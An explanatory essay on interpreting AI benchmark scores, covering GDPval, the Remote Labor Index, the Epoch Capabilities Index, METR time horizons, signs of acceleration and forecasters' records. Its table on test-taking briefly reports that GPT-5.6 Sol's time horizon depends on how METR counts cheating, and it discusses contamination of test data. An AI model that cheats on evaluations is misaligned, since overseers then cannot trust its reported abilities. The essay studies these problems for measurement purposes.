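Two benchmarks from October 2025 use real paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal document or preparing a spreadsheet. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, and the tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts compared the model's result with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

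*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects covered fields including architecture, game development, video and product design. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and together they were worth about $144,000. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

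Several generations of models have appeared since, so neither score describes AI today. The two scores are still worth comparing, because a reader in October 2025 could have concluded from one that AI was close to matching professionals and from the other that it could do almost no paid work.

The projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer and used many more kinds of file. A client also rejects a project if one essential part is bad. Suppose a project has ten such parts and an agent gets each right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It completes 2.8% of projects (0.7¹⁰). At 90% per part, it completes 35%. An agent that scores near zero on whole projects may therefore still be able to do much of the work, and its score can rise quickly. To account for this, Mazeika and colleagues also compared AI systems' results with each other, and found steady improvement that the 2.5% did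 not show.

GDPval has a different weakness. Its expert graders often disagree about which result is better, with pairs agreeing 71% of the time. If graders make independent mistakes and there are no ties, that rate implies each grader picks the better result about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71). A model that was worse on every task would then still win about 18% of comparisons. These errors pull scores towards 50%, so they have little effect on a score of 47.6% but a large effect on a very low or very high one.

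Neither benchmark covers a whole job. GDPval leaves out work that needs proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require meetings with a client or whose results take months to judge. Success on either would not show whether AI could do the rest of the job.

### From a score to time saved

A model doesn't have to match professionals every time to be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model first and does the task by hand if the result is poor. Ignoring the time the model takes to run, the expert's average time is:

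time = checking time + (1 − success rate) × time by hand

GDPval tasks take an expert seven hours by hand on average, and the model succeeds on 47.6% of them. Assuming each check takes an hour and the expert redoes the failures by hand, the average falls to about 4.7 hours, which makes the expert 1.5 times as fast. With one-hour checks, the model saves time as long as its success rate is above one in seven, or 14%. If checking takes four hours, the average rises to 7.7 hours, and the same model makes the expert slower.

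The value of a score therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone can tell good work from bad. This helps explain how a model could do well on SWE-bench in early 2025 while experienced developers in METR's trial worked more slowly with AI. Checking a change to a large, unfamiliar-looking piece of code takes time even when the change is correct. The formula also assumes that the expert catches every bad result. If some get through, the time saved has to be weighed against the harm they cause.

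### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Some people doubted that skill at solving Mathematical Olympiad problems would lead to the ability to do research, because the problems have known solutions and even Kevin Buzzard, a gold medallist, could not at first help research mathematicians.

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann published this conjecture in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) briefly notes that the proof is in Lean and came via Claude, but leaves a full discussion for later. Sixteen months earlier, two AI systems had reached the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for the first time.

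Contest scores had been some evidence of research ability. To win an Olympiad gold, a system had to build arguments several pages long and recognise when they had gaps, and research needs both skills. No model could have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since none existed. Buzzard's career fits a link between contest success and research ability, because he could not do research when he won his medal but later became a research mathematician.

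The scores were almost no help in predicting when AI would solve a famous open problem, though. By July 2026 the Olympiad was saturated, so it could no longer show which system was closer to solving one. General models were also improving quickly at many things, which may have led to both the medal and the proof. If so, a better contest score was a sign of progress in research mathematics but didn't cause it.

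Attempts at a mathematical problem are also easier to check than most work. Once someone has stated the problem in Lean, the proof assistant can check every attempt without taking up anyone's time, so a system can keep trying until it succeeds. A system with a one in a thousand chance per attempt has a 99% chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts. No program can check a business strategy or a building design in this way. Riemann had already chosen the question, so the proof is strong evidence that AI can solve very hard problems but weak evidence that it can judge which problems are worth solving.

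### Test-taking, or general ability with a lag

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a strong version of the view that benchmarks mainly measure how well developers have prepared models for tests. They argue that training data overlaps with test data, that nobody can reliably detect all of the overlap, and that developers optimise for whatever the public watches. As evidence, they cite commercial models that could guess answer options testers had hidden.

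They also argue from theory that a low error rate on a test predicts a low error rate at work only if the tasks in both come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of task is as common in the test as it is at work. They think this condition never holds, because human life keeps producing new situations. But models will not necessarily fail when it doesn't hold. Researchers can measure how much worse models do on new kinds of task, and the results vary.

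Others see scores as an early sign of a general ability that takes time to affect the economy. Patwardhan and colleagues point to electricity, aeroplanes and computers, which took years or decades to spread because companies and rules had to change first.

| Observation | Which view it favours |
|---|---|
| ERNIE's lead on graduate-level science questions came entirely from leaked ones | Test-taking |
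| Maintainers reject about half of the AI changes that pass the tests | Test-taking, for the level of the score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how METR counts cheating | Test-taking |
| Models did well on exams in 2025 but completed 2.5% of freelance projects | Neither, since both views predict it |
| Newer models also write more changes that maintainers would merge | General ability |
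| AI proved the Riemann hypothesis | General ability, at least in mathematics |

Landgrebe and Smith also rely on models' low early scores on SWE-Bench Pro, though they concede that harder tasks explain part of the gap. Later models did much better, even on the section that uses private code, where memorised fixes are much less likely to explain the improvement.

The two views are easiest to compare when the same models have both a test score and a judgement from people who would use the work, as five models do in METR's study of maintainers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed them on 63, and acceptance by maintainers rose too. Acceptance seems to have risen about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference is barely distinguishable from chance and shrinks when METR includes only models that were the best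 of their time.

A large difference in scores therefore corresponded to a real difference in usefulness, but small differences were much less reliable. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems, only two fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Their scores would have been little help in choosing between the two for a project with strict maintainers.

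## Read a trend from many benchmarks

A rise in scores over several years is better evidence of progress than a small gap between two current models, but few benchmarks stay useful that long. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest section of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it was no longer useful for measuring progress.

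### Why one benchmark makes a poor trend line

Once models saturate a test, its makers usually release a harder one, on which scores start near zero. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. When the harder ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, ARC Prize reported that the best models scored under 1%. By November a model had scored 100%, with a test setup adapted to it. A chart that switched from the old test to the new one would show a fall in March, although no model had got worse.

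Even on a single test, equal gains in score don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Suppose a benchmark has 10 easy problems, 80 of medium difficulty and 10 that are far harder. A small improvement that lets a model solve the medium problems could raise its score from 10% to 90%. A much larger improvement after that would add nothing if the model still fell just short of solving the hardest problems.

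Near the ends of the scale, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are often a better guide than percentage points. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the first three FrontierMath scores in the table below. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the last.

| Best score on FrontierMath | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
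|---|---|---|
| 2% to 24%, with OpenAI's o3 | 22 | 15 |
| 24% to 40.7%, by the end of 2025 | 17 | 2.2 |
| 40.7% to 94%, by September 2026 | 53 | 23 |

The first two gains look similar in points, but the first is far larger in odds. Todd, who writes about AI progress, blames some of his poor forecasts on not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large as one from 10% to 20%.

Many well-known tests leave little room for higher scores. Zhu and colleagues estimated this room as the gap between 100% and models' average score, giving stronger models more weight. For models released between 2025 and April 2026, the gap was 62 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 11 on the 2025 AIME and 8 on GSM8K.

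### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one longer scale. In spring 2026 it combined 37 of them. It relies on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers:

P(correct) = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply success depends on ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

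Suppose model A took only an easy test and scored 73%, while model B took only a hard test and scored 27%. Model C took both and scored 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If a is 1 for both tests and the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, C's 88% puts its ability at 2, and its 50% then puts the hard test's difficulty at 2 as well. A's 73% puts its ability 1 above the easy test's difficulty, and B's 27% puts its ability 1 below the hard test's difficulty. Both therefore have an ability of 1, although their scores differ by 46 points.

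The comparison between A and B depends on C's scores. If C's developer had trained it specially for the easy test and it had scored 95% there, the hard test would appear to have a difficulty of about 2.9. B's estimated ability would rise to about 1.9, well above A's, although neither model had changed. With dozens of tests and many models, one distorted score matters less, but the index can't correct for a distortion that affects most of the tests.

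Saturated tests also add little information. When a = 1, a score of 50% on 100 questions gives an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.2. At 97%, the standard error is about 0.6.

The units of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 165 is therefore three quarters as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it is not 10% better than GPT-5. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since moved to the top of the index.

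A single number summarizes models well only if one general ability explains most of the differences between them. When Epoch calculated separate versions of its index, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, which reverses the two models' order on the full index. GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 6 points, more than the 4 points between first and third place on the full index. Which model leads can therefore depend on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

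*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

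P(success) = logistic(k × (log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and k is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. H is called the 50% time horizon because that chance is 50% when t equals H. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

The first four results below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the fifth from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the sixth from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

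| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Not given |
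| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Not given |

METR first found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase per year.

A time horizon is how long a task takes a person, and agents usually finish much faster, so Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview could "work for" at least 16 hours is misleading. The even chance of success at a two-hour horizon is an average over two-hour tasks, and the chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2.3 hours, the model always solved roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

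### Why Mythos Preview was at the limit

Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires tasks that it often fails. METR's suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the rest had estimated times. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and told Anthropic that Mythos Preview was "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks.

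Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and 1 hour at 80%, which makes k about 0.36. For a rough calculation, suppose a stronger model has the same k and all 31 long tasks take exactly eight hours. If it solves 23 of them, the formula gives a horizon of about 60 hours. If it solves 26, the horizon is about 185 hours. Solving three more tasks triples the estimate, but in either case the model's horizon is clearly well above eight hours.

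METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

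### How the tasks shape the horizon

When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate of how long time horizons had taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

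The method also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the 228 tasks with 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easier range before early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in horizons during that period may have come from the time scale. Horizon growth since then has been in the harder range.

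Human completion times add more uncertainty, because METR leaves out failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting those attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, the slope could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

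The bigger question is how the horizon relates to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human times measure how long the tasks take someone new to the project. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's.

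METR's own caveats give reason to expect some of that gap, and METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons. A constant gap also would not change the growth rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If the gap keeps growing, the doubling time on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to how quickly AI takes on longer pieces of real work.

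### A fixed task with an arbitrary multiple

A developer can keep changes in the tasks from affecting the trend by giving every model the same task. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

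Anthropic warns against reading much into the 52-fold speedup, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Suppose the original program takes 520 seconds. Opus 4 cuts this to 173 seconds, the person to 130 and Mythos Preview to 10. If the original had also contained a pointless pause of 520 seconds, which all three would have deleted, the same finished programs would be 6, 8 and 104 times as fast as the original.

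The comparison between them would not change, because in both cases Mythos Preview's program is 17 times as fast as Opus 4's and 13 times as fast as the person's. In eleven months, Claude went from doing slightly worse than a skilled person given a working day to doing far better. This is strong evidence of progress at this kind of task. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview is 17 times as capable, since one clever change can make a program several times as fast. It also doesn't show that Anthropic can train its large models 52 times as fast, because the code for training them has presumably been optimized much more already.

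### Tell an acceleration from a change in the measurement

Release dates alone can make a trend line steeper, even if research isn't getting any faster. Suppose the score of a developer's best model rises by one point a month. In January the developer releases a model it finished in September, and in March it releases one it has just finished. The published score rises by six points in two months, three times the true rate.

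In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked which best predicted scores over the next six months. This is a harder test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can fit almost any set of points it is given. To reduce the effect of release dates, Epoch repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated between record-setting models.

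Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the trend best, one for earlier models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, write out long chains of thought before answering. The fourth measure, a machine learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so recent training may have helped less there. The other three consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

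Extra spending can also speed up a trend temporarily. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January figures, links the faster growth since 2024 to rising spending on reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its computing budget increases the share 50-fold, but can then at most double it. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no clear sign of a slowdown yet.

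Todd considered these possibilities in spring 2026, after Mythos Preview appeared to make six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The jump could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after falling behind. Anthropic could also have done an unusually large training run, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Two other explanations implied lasting acceleration: AI had learned general skills that carry over to longer and longer tasks, or it was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd found the fluke and the large training run most plausible, because estimates of researcher uplift were too small to explain the jump.

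Todd also listed what to watch next, including Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon, which would be about 6 hours if the jump was real. In October, Todd reported that the record had passed 3 hours in April and seemed on track to reach 6 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview therefore probably fell short of 6 hours, although progress was still much faster than most people had forecast.

Revenue was another of Todd's indicators, because companies can't easily game it. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But combined revenue can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows 10-fold. Their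 combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing at roughly these rates, so much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share.

By November there was more data. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found this acceleration on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which makes a single lucky model a much less likely explanation. But dprkay replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Both interpretations include a lasting acceleration, but they lead to different forecasts because a jump from a larger model doesn't repeat every year.

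Epoch's public index does not show the same acceleration. It rose about 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), then about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). Three models give only a rough trend, and METR's analysis covered one company and included models that Anthropic had not released. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics drives more of the recent progress on Epoch's. The acceleration could therefore be real at Anthropic, or in coding, without appearing in an index of the whole field.

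### How well forecasters did

Contamination, flattering test setups and weak validity are all reasons to discount a high score, but the record of past forecasts is a reason not to discount too heavily. In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened, and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

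| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

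Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and in November AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

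Forecasts over a single year were better. In the survey that Epoch AI examined, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right, and forecasts for several other benchmarks were close. The main exception was the hacking benchmark Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. But even one-year forecasts can go wrong quickly. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for METR's 50% horizon at year-end was 24 hours, and a model reached about 12 hours within weeks.

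Benchmark scores that beat a forecast rose quickly, but targeted training could explain the rise. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that people on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated economic and other indicators. More recently, though, the revenue and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis also exceeded expectations, and neither depends on a benchmark. According to Todd, forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now were right. The rising scores reflected real progress in mathematics and programming, but anyone who used them to forecast the whole economy would have expected far too much.
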